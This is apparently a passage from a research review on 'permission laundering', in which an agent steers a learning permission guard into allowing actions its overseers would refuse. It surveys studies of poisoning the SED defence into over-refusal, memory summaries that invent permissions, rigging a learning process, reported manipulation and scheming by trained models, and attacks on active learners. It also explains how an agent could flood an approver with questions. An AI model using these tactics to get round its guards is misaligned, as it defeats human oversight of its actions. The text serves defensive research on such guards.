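*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) offers another way to test a learning process. It covers AI systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. The goal is a *reward function*, which scores each possible outcome.

A learning process is *riggable* if the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can change the reward function it expects to learn. Write h for a complete history of actions and observations, π for the policy and e(h) for the average reward function that the system learns from h. The process is *unriggable* if

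Σₕ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. It is *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts about the environment, μ, which the history can reveal but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, and the sum covers all possible environments. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

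Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask recommends. Banking is the easier way to earn reward.

- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, since the chance of "banker" is 50% either way. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because the choice of parent can change the answer.
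- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.

We can apply these definitions to a guard by replacing the reward function with the allowance. The guard in the architects' office is riggable, because whether it ends up allowing Staff mailings depends on whether the assistant requests one early. Like the child in the third case, the assistant chooses the result by choosing what to ask.

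One of the paper's experiments closely resembles this. In a small simulated world, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but until the system asked, it treated doctor and banker as equally likely to be the right career. It learned not to ask and went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the correct reward function. A system that could not influence its learning process earned 0.9.

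The definitions don't fit a guard perfectly, because the school's guard has an uninfluenceable belief but a riggable allowance. A trial can reveal whether a class is safe but can't change it, so the average of the guard's beliefs stays at 0.3 whatever trial the agent chooses. But the chance that the guard allows a class is zero without a trial, 30% with a fully revealing one and 60% with the one that suits the agent best. Armstrong and colleagues' system can act on an average of several reward functions, while a guard has to turn its belief into a decision, and the agent can exploit the threshold for that decision.

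The two cases also differ in motive. The system in the paper maximises the same reward it is learning, so it has a reason to interfere if the learning process is riggable. A guard is separate from its agent, and the agent may have no interest in a wider allowance even when a riggable guard makes laundering possible.

Armstrong and colleagues propose fixing this by having the system learn what it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. A system told to maximise whatever someone wrote there an hour ago can't influence its goal. A system told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own goal. A system told to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on again gains nothing by interfering. The office could do something similar by basing the guard's rule only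 on the owner's answers to a fixed list of questions, so that the assistant's requests didn't affect the rule.

This requires the office to decide a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The owner's answers also have to be outside the agent's control. If the assistant can talk her into accepting more, a fixed list of questions will record her changed opinion.

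### Which part of laundering is a modelling error?

The bakery's guard raised its limit because it learned from payments that its own rule had let through, and those payments were no evidence of what the owner would accept. A guard that reasoned correctly would have kept its limit the same even after thousands of such payments. The guard in the architects' office made a different error. It ignored that the assistant had chosen all four mailings.

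A guard that reasons perfectly would correct both errors, but an agent could still provide it with just enough evidence to reach the threshold, or stay silent when there could be an innocent reason for doing so. Raising the threshold makes the first tactic much less useful. In the school example, it reduces the agent's gain from 300 unsafe classes per 1,000 to 16. Silence becomes less useful as the guard learns more about which requests the agent could have made, for instance by seeing the tasks people give the agent.

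## What have experiments with agents and adaptive guards found?

No published experiment appears to have tested permission laundering, in which an agent chooses harmless requests that lead a guard to allow something it should block. The closest studies each leave out part of this. In some, the guard learns only from attacks. In others, the researchers choose the requests instead of the agent. Still others study an agent's memory and have no guard.

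Researchers rarely test even ordinary detectors against an attacker who adapts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compared systems that detect when an attacker has taken over an agent, and found only one whose developers had tried adaptive attackers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* describes two proposed guards that would be suitable to test. Both update a policy whenever the user allows or denies an action, without letting the user prevent or undo the update.

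### One attack can make a defence too strict

The most direct test of a learning defence concerns SED, which Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) designed in *Self-Evolving Defense* to turn each successful attack into a written rule. After the agent finishes a task, a language model judge reads everything the agent did. If the judge finds harm, the system writes a policy that describes when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. Before later tasks, SED adds the three most relevant policies to the agent's instructions, along with any more general policies that cover them. SED therefore leads the agent to refuse actions, whereas a guard would block them itself.

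In the original tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions, SED cut the success rate of attacks from 49.0% to 0.42%. The agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before.

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found a problem that those averages had not revealed. In a simulated Slack workspace, the agent followed a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and SED's judge correctly classified the episode as harmful. But SED could then write a rule against all membership changes, when it should have learned to ignore only those that come from untrusted text. In one batch of ten runs, 10 of the 25 rules it proposed were too broad.

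The researchers then froze SED's memory and gave the agent five legitimate requests to invite people or add them to channels. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. When the memory contained only an ordinary attack, the agent completed all 50 requests. After one additional episode with the hidden membership instruction, it completed 18 of 50. It still completed every unrelated task, so an average over many kinds of task would have hidden most of the damage. Planted instructions also still failed in all 60 attempts.

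More poisoned episodes did no further damage. As the agent went on with harmless work, its success on the affected requests recovered to about 60% to 65%, but SED never deleted the rule. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a second batch of ten runs gave a success rate of 52% instead of 36%. The attack also needs an agent that obeys the planted instruction, and two of the newer models tested, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, never obeyed it.

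Noor and Jiang tried two repairs. One showed SED a similar but legitimate request while it was writing the rule, and the other automatically checked each new rule for excessive breadth. On the original agent model, the legitimate example raised success from 52% to 82%, and the check raised it to 88%. On a second model, the example raised success from 44% to 72%, and the check raised it to 60%. Neither repair is clearly better. Some of the remaining refusals were not caused by excessive breadth, because the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request that the rule explicitly exempted.

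The researchers also made five attempts to corrupt SED more directly:

- They tried to get an attacker's instructions stored inside a policy, but SED summarised the attack without copying its text.
- They added extra memories to crowd out a useful policy, but SED selects policies by relevance and still found it.
- They added related policies in the hope that SED would combine them into an unsafe one, but it kept or strengthened the protection.
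- They planted false reports that an attack had succeeded, but the judge believed none of the ten.
- They split a harmful act into steps that each looked harmless, but the judge recognised the harm in all three cases.

The false reports could only have made SED stricter, by convincing the judge of harm that hadn't happened, while the other four attempts could have weakened its protection. None of the five was laundering, because none used a series of honest, harmless requests. SED would have learned nothing from such a series, since it stores only episodes that the judge considers harmful.

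### Why learning from harm leads to over-refusal

A guard that learns only from harm can generalise too far in only one direction. Suppose the guard in the architects' office starts by allowing all 300 mailings, 50 of which are false allows, and learns only from the owner's refusals. She refuses to let the payroll sheet go to the supplier. The guard could draw any of these rules from her refusal:

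| Rule | Mailings refused | Over-refusals | False allows left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the Staff folder | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing to this supplier | 6 | 5 | 49 |
| No attachments at all | 300 | 250 | 0 |

The second and third rules are mistakes, but neither adds a false allow. In the notation used to define laundering, every update to this guard leaves an allowance no larger than the one before:

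Pₜ₊₁ ⊆ Pₜ

Laundering needs the allowance to grow, so it can't succeed against SED. By contrast, a guard that learns only from approvals can only widen its allowance, so when it generalises too far, the result is a false allow. Noor and Jiang's failed attempts to weaken SED are therefore little evidence that a guard that learns from approvals would resist laundering.

Real systems follow this pattern only roughly. SED can rewrite its policies, and its judge makes mistakes. Noor and Jiang saw the judge classify legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, which led to unnecessary restrictions even without an attacker. They didn't measure how often this happens.

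*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning guard. Each entry in its memory pairs the conditions for blocking an attack with the conditions for allowing a harmless request that resembles it. When the researchers removed these paired conditions in tests with agents, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, and the share of attacks that got through fell from 25.9% to 19.4%. This is what one would expect if a memory of attacks alone pushes a guard towards refusal.

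This guard also learns what to allow, so an attacker can try to make it allow more. Choi and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls the feedback and gets harmful requests recorded as safe in the guard's memory. With a poisoning rate of 20%, the guard accepted 2.5% of harmful requests, up from 2.1%. The opposite attack, recording harmless requests as harmful, raised over-refusal from 10.8% to 15.4%. Even an attacker who could write directly to the memory never raised acceptance of harmful requests above 2.5%, but could raise over-refusal to 32.1%.

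These results are more encouraging than those for SED, but they don't settle the question for laundering. The simulated attackers relied on false labels, which a launderer doesn't need. The tests also measured the average acceptance rate, while a launderer may need the guard to accept only one particular action. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the guard's instructions and writes entries aimed at the conditions for allowing requests.

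Some evidence suggests that learning from success has the opposite effect from learning from harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, with no attacks or harmful examples, and summarise useful strategies in its memory. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

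In another of their tests, the memory contained past cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each had received. One customer service agent had learned that refunds earn good feedback, so it offered them to customers who hadn't asked. In over 60% of cases, leading models chose the action that had scored well before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. Shao and colleagues wrote these cases by hand, and the memory belonged to the agent, not to a guard, but the refund case resembles the mistake of the guard in the office.

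### Harmless requests before an attack

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tested whether harmless requests earlier in a session weaken a defence that looks for harm spread over several steps. The researchers inserted up to eight harmless requests before each of 30 harmful tasks, and the defence did not become consistently weaker. But they had fixed the requests in advance, and the defence learned no new rule from them, so the result is weak evidence about laundering.

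Approvals can remain in force after the task they were given for, even when no guard generalises from them. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that approvals retained from earlier harmless tasks raised the success rate of later attacks by up to 35.1 percentage points. *From Approval to Abuse* (2026) examines cases where a user explicitly approves a reusable rule that is wider than the task requires. A learning guard could worsen both problems by extending an approval to actions the user never saw.

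### When an agent's memory invents a permission

An agent that works for months can't reread every message, so it may rely on a summary of what people have permitted. Cerruti and colleagues tested whether such summaries remain accurate when nobody is attacking. In their benchmark, EAL-Bench, one language model (the writer) turns an organisation's messages into a memory. Another (the executor) handles later requests using only that memory. A hidden ledger tracks what is authorised by applying the valid permission changes in order. *False authority* means that the memory presents an action as authorised when, according to the ledger, it isn't.

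In one case, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. An amendment then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a record in the purchasing software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record has no authority to grant permission, but the writer adds refreshments to the stored permission. When someone asks for $6,000 of reception refreshments, the executor places the order.

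The tests covered purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, with seven writers and two executors. When writers kept structured permission records and updated them a few messages at a time, they created false authority for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Once false authority was in the memory, executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced each faulty memory with a correct one and repeated the same requests, the executors carried out the unauthorised action in only 1 of 390 trials, so nearly all the failures came from the memory.

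Most of the errors arose because the writers worked from their own earlier summaries. The table shows the averages over the three areas.

| How the writer made the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Structured records, from the full history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated in steps | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| The same, but rebuilt from the full history every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |
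| Free text, from the full history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated in steps | 14.9% | 90.2% |

Rebuilding the memory helps only until the next misleading message. In one purchasing test, executors carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the writer rebuilt the memory after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Rebuilding also requires the writer to read up to three times as much text.

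Cerruti and colleagues traced the errors to two causes. In purchasing and finance, most errors came from writers mistaking a comment about a permission for a change to it. False authority formed for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when the history contained no repeats of an outdated permission, and for 17.5% when it contained two. In cybersecurity, errors more often arose because the writer failed to save a valid change, so a permission remained in the memory after someone had withdrawn it.

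One remedy kept only records whose cited sources all had the power to grant permission. It cut the share of unauthorised requests carried out from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut the share of authorised requests carried out from 93.1% to 53.2%. Many valid permissions disappeared because their records also cited a colleague without that power.

Another test is relevant to guards that learn from what they have allowed, like the one in the bakery. After each request, the researchers added a line to the history stating the executor's decision, and the writer updated the memory from it. A control group received the same number of updates with no useful content. After three rounds, the writers had created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log, including some that came from lines reporting a refusal. The control group had 4 records that cited only the log.

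Despite these records, the share of unauthorised requests carried out rose by less than 3 percentage points. The share of authorised requests carried out changed more, ending 14.3 points below the control group's. The bakery's guard drifted much further, but its agent made hundreds of payments, each chosen to push the limit outwards. EAL-Bench used requests prepared by the researchers and had only three rounds.

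EAL-Bench shows that permissions can widen before a guard has generalised at all. Even if the approver answered every question correctly, a guard that reads a faulty summary of her answers would learn from false labels. The benchmark's rates probably overstate how often this happens in practice, because the histories are invented and the researchers refined them to include difficult cases.

### Does the agent have to intend it?

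An agent could widen what a guard allows without planning to, if its training rewards doing so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied the basic idea in learning systems that change the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Its designers want only the first, but training it for accuracy rewards both.

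To find out when learners take the unintended route, they built a small game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

In the experiment, cooperating lost a learner half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next. The researchers trained the learners only on the current round's reward, so they should always have defected, and with ordinary training methods they did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, and the learners often cooperated. None of them had been rewarded for thinking ahead, but the selection favoured those that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

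Q-learning, a standard method without this selection, also failed in three of five runs, where it continued to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its last one, so it credited the current cooperation with rewards that its previous cooperation had earned.

An unnecessary harmless request similarly takes the agent a little time now and may prevent a refusal later. If a developer rewards an agent only for the current task but repeatedly keeps the version that completes the most work over a month, the surviving versions could be those that collect easy approvals early.

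In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made users' interests change faster and further. This effect appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so the problem may not show up in weak learners. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner wouldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the small game but not in the news service.

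Later studies have found related behaviour in language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained to get good ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate them, although no attacker was involved. According to *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), training that didn't reward scheming still increased the difference between how models behaved when monitored and unmonitored. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) considers models that influence their own training by choosing what to try. All three make accidental laundering more plausible, but none includes a guard whose rule the model could change.

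Two other studies let the overseer adapt as well. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learned when to ask for help while an overseer learned when to check. At first, each did so in about 40% to 50% of safe situations. This fell below 10% on average, while the overseer kept checking at least 98% of risky situations. The agent and overseer were cooperating, so the agent had nothing to gain from making a risky situation look safe.

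The simulations in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) include opponents who build trust in order to exploit it. Even so, players who monitored a partner only occasionally after a period of good conduct did well in a wide range of games. But each player judged a partner by its conduct in the same repeated game, whereas a guard that generalises treats an agent's good conduct with floor plans as evidence of how it will behave with payroll sheets.

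### The missing experiment

To test laundering directly, researchers would need to know the right answer for every possible action. They could simulate an office with a few thousand actions and decide in advance which ones lie inside the true limit. A script would then play the approver and always answer correctly, so any false allow must come from how the guard generalises. Human approvers would make the results hard to interpret because people sometimes approve overreach, as participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* did.

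The experiment should include several guards that learn from the same kind of record. One could adopt the shortest rule that fits, and another could put past decisions into a language model's prompt. A third could use the Closure algorithm, which can't make a false allow if the labels are correct and it can express the true limit, so a false allow from that guard would show that something was wrong with the set-up. At first, the guards should learn only from the approver's answers. A later version could let them learn from their own allowances too.

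Each guard would face several agents, and the tasks would have to leave these agents some choice about what to request.

| Agent | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Makes ordinary requests in random order | How often the guard goes wrong without any steering |
| Is told to widen the allowance using only acceptable requests | Whether laundering is possible against this guard |
| Is trained to finish a long series of tasks quickly | Whether laundering develops without an instruction |
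| Is trained on each task separately, with no credit for later ones | Whether it depends on long-term rewards |

*MONA* (2025) studies short-sighted training like that of the last agent as a way to stop agents from gaming their rewards over several steps. It warns that such an agent may still have an incentive to nudge its overseer if it can, so this group might still show some permission laundering. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that the researchers could also bring the long-term incentive back if they chose between versions of the short-sighted agent by their total output.

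An efficient agent might request varied, easy things first because they are easy, and widen what its guard allows only as a side effect. As another control, the researchers could train agents in pairs, with each agent's guard learning from the other agent's requests. As long as the two agents don't share what they learn, neither can gain by steering the guard that learns from it. If unpaired agents widened the guards' allowances more than paired agents did, they probably did so because they benefited from it.

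The main measure should be what the guard would allow, whether or not the agent has requested it. After every ten requests, the researchers would copy the guard, stop the copy from learning and test it on every action in the office. They would count its false allows and over-refusals, and compare agents after the same number of requests. They should also record whether the agent ever uses a false allow, because an agent that widens the allowance out of habit may never do so.

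The approval rate would not help detect laundering, because a successful launderer's requests are all approved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly treats approval and correct outcomes as separate measures, because approval can reflect the reviewer's behaviour more than the system's quality. It also warns that a log of executed actions leaves out the proposals that an agent abandoned. In laundering, the abandoned requests could be the most informative, because an approver's refusal might have corrected the guard if the agent had submitted them.

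Ten runs were enough to show SED's over-refusal, but this experiment would need far more. Suppose a guard makes a serious false allow in 10% of runs with random requests and in 20% with a trained agent. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 200 runs per group. With ten runs per group, the trained agent would be expected to produce a serious false allow in only one more run than random requests would.

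## Does it help if the guard asks a person when it is unsure?

Asking helps if the guard recognises the cases it could get wrong and the person answers carefully. Many guards ask only when their confidence is low, but a guard can be confident and wrong. A stricter guard asks unless every rule that fits its record would allow the action. Under certain assumptions, it never wrongly allows an action, but one careless answer can break that guarantee.

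### Asking where confidence is low

In *active learning*, the learner chooses which cases a person should label, usually the ones it is least sure about. One common method uses the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. If a guard puts the chance of approval at 55% and the chance of refusal at 45%, the margin is 10 points and the guard asks a person. If the chances are 95% and 5%, it decides by itself. This saves work, because the guard learns little from answers about obvious cases.

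An active learner normally picks from a large pool of unlabelled cases, but a permission guard's pool contains only what the agent requests. If a library's agent handles loans, mail and purchases but never requests anything that involves readers' personal data, the guard has no such case to ask about. The guard could make up its own questions, but *Reliable prediction*, an essay on predicting people's answers, warns that learners which do this may ask "weird" questions that aren't informative. The essay suggests drawing the questions from a realistic model of what comes up.

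The missing cases would do no harm if the guard stayed unsure about them, because it would ask a person as soon as the agent made such a request. But approvals of other actions can make it confident about these cases too. The developer's linear guard had never received an approval for touching secrets inside the project folder, yet it could estimate the chance of approval at 86%. If it asked only when its estimate was below 80%, it would let the agent read the passwords and never receive the refusal that could correct it.

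*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) shows how a confident learner can get stuck this way. A traveller repeatedly crosses a network in which the cost of each route depends on three unknown weights. After taking the middle route, which costs 13, the traveller makes a natural guess at the weights and estimates that the top route costs 14. The top route actually costs 12, but the traveller never discovers this because they never try it.

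Measurements in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggest that a confidence threshold may achieve little. A language model sorted tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, so that a user's rules could apply to them. When a simulated user banned a category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. Referring low-confidence cases to a person reduced this to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, so most mistakes were confident ones. Nobody was trying to mislead the model in these tests.

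### Attacks on learners that ask

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) argue in *Adversarial Active Learning* that security researchers have good reason to use active learning, because attackers keep changing their methods and classifiers constantly need new labels. They also identify open problems that arise when existing methods face an adversary, and propose a framework for experiments.

*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) showed that an attacker can exploit how a learner chooses which pictures to ask a person about. The attacker adds a faint pattern to pictures so that the learner selects them for labelling, a person gives them the label the attacker wants, and the retrained learner associates the pattern with that label. The attacker can then add the pattern to any other picture to get the same label. The person doesn't have to make a mistake, because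 the attacker can start with pictures for which that label is correct. Screening out unusual pictures is a poor defence, since the learner needs unusual cases to improve.

*Adversarial Learning* (2017) investigated one possible defence, mixing different ways of selecting cases. A guard that sometimes asked at random, for instance, would be harder to predict. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021) reports that active learning is vulnerable to poisoning when it builds on a network trained for another task. It also describes an earlier method in which a person labels the low-confidence cases and the model labels the rest. A guard built this way would train on its own confident mistakes. Mendez (2025) studies how attackers can use active learning to plant hidden behaviour in image classifiers.

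Unlike these attackers, who need the learner to ask about their examples, a launderer needs the guard not to ask about its harmful request. It is happy for the guard to ask about its harmless ones.

### A guard that asks unless every rule agrees

The strongest response to these problems is for the guard to ignore its confidence and check whether the rules that fit its record disagree. It allows a request if every such rule would allow it, and otherwise it asks. This is the Closure algorithm, except that doubtful cases go to the approver.

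Suppose the library's guard describes each request by d yes-or-no features, and the manager accepts a request only if it has every feature in a set R. The guard isn't given R, so it keeps the set K of features shared by all requests approved so far. It allows a request without asking only if the request has every feature in K.

Every request the person correctly approves has all the features in R, so those features all stay in K. Any request the guard allows therefore has them too, so the guard can't make a false allow, whichever requests the agent chooses.

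One example has five features: it is free of charge, inside the library's own systems, during opening hours, reversible, and free of personal data. The manager requires only the last two.

| Request | Features it lacks | Manager's answer | Features the guard then requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a loan | None | Approved | All five |
| Renew a loan at night | Opening hours | Approved | Free, internal, reversible, no personal data |
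| Order a returnable book from a supplier | Free, internal | Approved | Reversible, no personal data |
| Mail a reader's address to the supplier | Internal, reversible, no personal data | Refused | Reversible, no personal data |

Varied, harmless requests misled the guard in the architects' office. Here, such requests bring the allowance to the true limit but can't move it past that.

### How many questions the guard needs

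After the first approval, the guard asks only about requests that lack at least one feature in K. Each further approval therefore removes at least one feature from K, which can happen at most d times. So the manager approves at most d + 1 of the guard's questions, or 21 if there are 20 features. The same limit applies if the manager can also require a feature to be absent, because the first approval leaves only one possible condition per feature.

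The number of questions she refuses has no such small limit. A refusal shows that she requires at least one of the missing features, but not which. The guard can then refuse any later request that lacks all of those features, but the agent can keep finding combinations that earlier answers don't settle.

Suppose she requires 3 of 20 features, and the only approved request so far had all 20. The agent now makes requests that each lack a different set of ten features, always including at least one that she requires. There are

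184,756 − 19,448 = 165,308

such requests, and no refusal settles any of the others. At ten seconds each, they would take her about 460 hours. The agent would gain no permissions from this, but it could make the guard unusable. Li and colleagues note the general problem: for this kind of rule, the number of questions can grow at least as fast as 2^(d/2).

They also describe a learner that would suit the library better. It guesses "no" whenever it is uncertain, and learns only when someone tells it that it was wrong. A guard that worked this way would refuse doubtful requests without asking and wait for people to complain. It would make at most d + 1 over-refusals, provided someone corrected each one, which is reasonable to expect because people notice when a guard blocks their work. The agent would have to be prevented from filing complaints itself, or it could take up just as much of the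 manager's time.

### What the theory guarantees

In Li and colleagues' "knows what it knows" framework, the learner must either answer each case accurately or ask, even if an adversary chooses every case. One inaccurate answer counts as failure, and the number of questions must have an upper bound. The guarantee assumes that the correct rule is among those the learner considers.

The bound depends on how many rules are possible. Suppose a bar has 20 regulars, and one of them always starts a fight unless a particular peacemaker is also there. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. If a learner predicting fights asks only when the remaining possibilities disagree, each answer eliminates at least one, so it needs at most 379 questions. Memorising the outcome for each group of regulars would mean learning over a million outcomes.

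El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study learners that may decline to answer. They prove that a learner makes no errors if it answers only when all the rules consistent with its training data agree, provided the correct rule is among them. No other error-free method can answer more cases. They point out that this differs from the usual approach of setting a threshold on a confidence score.

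The strategy doesn't require a list of all the rules. For a linear classifier, the learner adds the new case to its record first as an approval, then as a refusal instead. If a straight boundary could separate approvals from refusals both times, the record is consistent with either answer, so the learner declines to answer.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that with a finite number of rules, the share of cases the learner declines shrinks as its record grows. This result assumes that the recorded cases and the later ones are independent draws from the same source, which isn't true when an agent chooses them. The guard would still make no false allows, but nothing would limit how often it asked. Even with independent draws, an error-free learner of linear classifiers has to decline every case from some sources.

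*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) allows a few errors so that the learner can ask fewer questions. An attacker can insert any number of correctly labelled cases into a stream of ordinary ones. The learner's total error counts every wrong answer and every ordinary case it declines, but not the inserted cases it declines. If the learner knows how ordinary cases are distributed, this total is at most of the order of d² log T, where T is the number of cases and d is again the VC dimension. For the library's rules, the VC dimension equals the number of features.

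Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this result. Their learner gives at most

d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

wrong answers and declines at most 2T/β ordinary cases on average, where β is a number that the designer chooses. With 20 features and 10,000 cases, the limits are:

| β | Most wrong answers | Most ordinary cases declined, on average |
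|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 640 | 2 |
| 100 | 320 | 200 |
| 10 | 166 | 2,000 |

These are worst-case limits, and some of the wrong answers could be over-refusals. Even so, they give little assurance to the library, where a single false allow could expose every reader's data. The guarantees are weaker if the learner doesn't know how ordinary cases are distributed, and weaker still if the attacker can adapt to the learner's decisions, as an agent can.

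The two papers also assume that the learner gets different feedback than a guard does. In Goel and colleagues' main model, the learner sees the correct label after every case, even when it has given its own answer. Blanchard and colleagues also cover learners that see no label after declining. A guard that learns from an approver gets the correct answer only when it asks, as in the "knows what it knows" framework.

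Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, also study a learner that gets feedback only when it asks. The learner asks a mentor, and its aim is to avoid irreversible harm. They assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Their first result is that, despite this assumption, a learner that asks about a shrinking share of cases is almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes the right action in each independent of the others. A learner that asks few questions leaves most sections unexplored and has to guess there.

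Results are better if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The learner then keeps a weighted set of possible policies and picks one to follow. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. Over time, its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of cases it asks about both fall towards zero.

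The guard's questions become less frequent only slowly when there are many features. With n features and T cases, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). For ten features and 10,000 cases, the bound is about 8,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The assumption about similar situations is also hard to satisfy for permissions. A floor plan and a payroll sheet may differ only in the name of their folder, yet only the floor plan is harmless to send. Plaut and colleagues expect that some assumption like this is necessary. They prove that it can be impossible for a learner to avoid all mistakes, even when the rules are simple by the usual measure. The library's guard can achieve zero false allows because it considers a finite number of rules, so enough questions will always settle them.

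### When the guard doesn't record the right feature

Suppose the library's guard doesn't record whether a request involves personal data. After the same three approvals, the only condition left is that the action must be reversible. The agent asks to copy readers' loan histories into a shared folder, which someone could reverse by deleting the copy. Every rule that fits the record would allow this, so the guard allows it without asking a person.

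As with the developer's guard, only a contradictory answer would reveal the missing feature, and the agent can avoid making requests that would lead to one.

A guard can also record every relevant feature and still be unable to express the true limit. Suppose the manager would accept any request that either stays inside the library's systems or involves no personal data. The agent asks to update a reader's address in the catalogue, and then to send a book list to a supplier. The manager correctly approves both. The first request involves personal data and the second leaves the library's systems, so the guard stops requiring either condition. It will then let the agent send readers' addresses to the supplier. Adding a combined feature, "internal or no personal data", would prevent this, but someone would have to think of it in advance.

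El-Yaniv and Wiener show in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that a learner can do well even when no available rule is perfect. Under a technical condition on the errors, it can do as well as the best available rule on the cases it answers, while declining a shrinking share of cases. But the best available rule may still allow actions that the manager would refuse.

### When the approver makes one mistake

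The cautious guard assumes that every approval is correct, and it never restores a feature it has dropped from its list of requirements. Suppose it has learned that the manager requires 3 of 20 features. It allows 2¹⁷ = 131,072 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, all of them acceptable. The manager then mistakenly approves a request that lacks one required feature. The guard drops that feature and now allows twice as many combinations, 262,144, half of which are false allows.

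If the request lacked all three, the guard would drop every remaining condition and allow everything. It would then never ask her another question, so she would have no chance to correct it.

This changes what the agent can gain by wasting her time. If she wrongly approves 1% of the requests she should refuse, the agent has a 50% chance of at least one wrong approval after 69 such requests, and a 95% chance after about 300. It has more than 165,000 to choose from. This produces the same false allows as laundering, though it isn't strictly laundering because the agent is making requests outside the true limit.

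A guard can allow for mistakes by averaging over many answers, but this takes a lot of them. By a formula in *Knows What It Knows*, a learner that wants to estimate how often a person would approve one type of request, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence, needs

ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

answers about that type. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis that also corrects some of Goel and colleagues' arguments, adds random labelling errors to their model. It finds a learner that copes with both the errors and the attacker, but only for rules with a single threshold, such as a spending limit, and only if the learner knows how ordinary cases are distributed.

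### How well do people answer?

An experiment with 113 people suggests that mistaken approvals could be far more common than 1%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for one day. It proposed 11 actions that its tasks required and 7 that went beyond them. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on actions that a language model referred to them. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories.

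| | Decided on every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of questions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with automated review comes closest to testing a guard that asks when it should. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants and handled eight of the others itself. Participants still approved the overreaching actions almost half the time, and a better choice of which actions to refer could not have prevented this.

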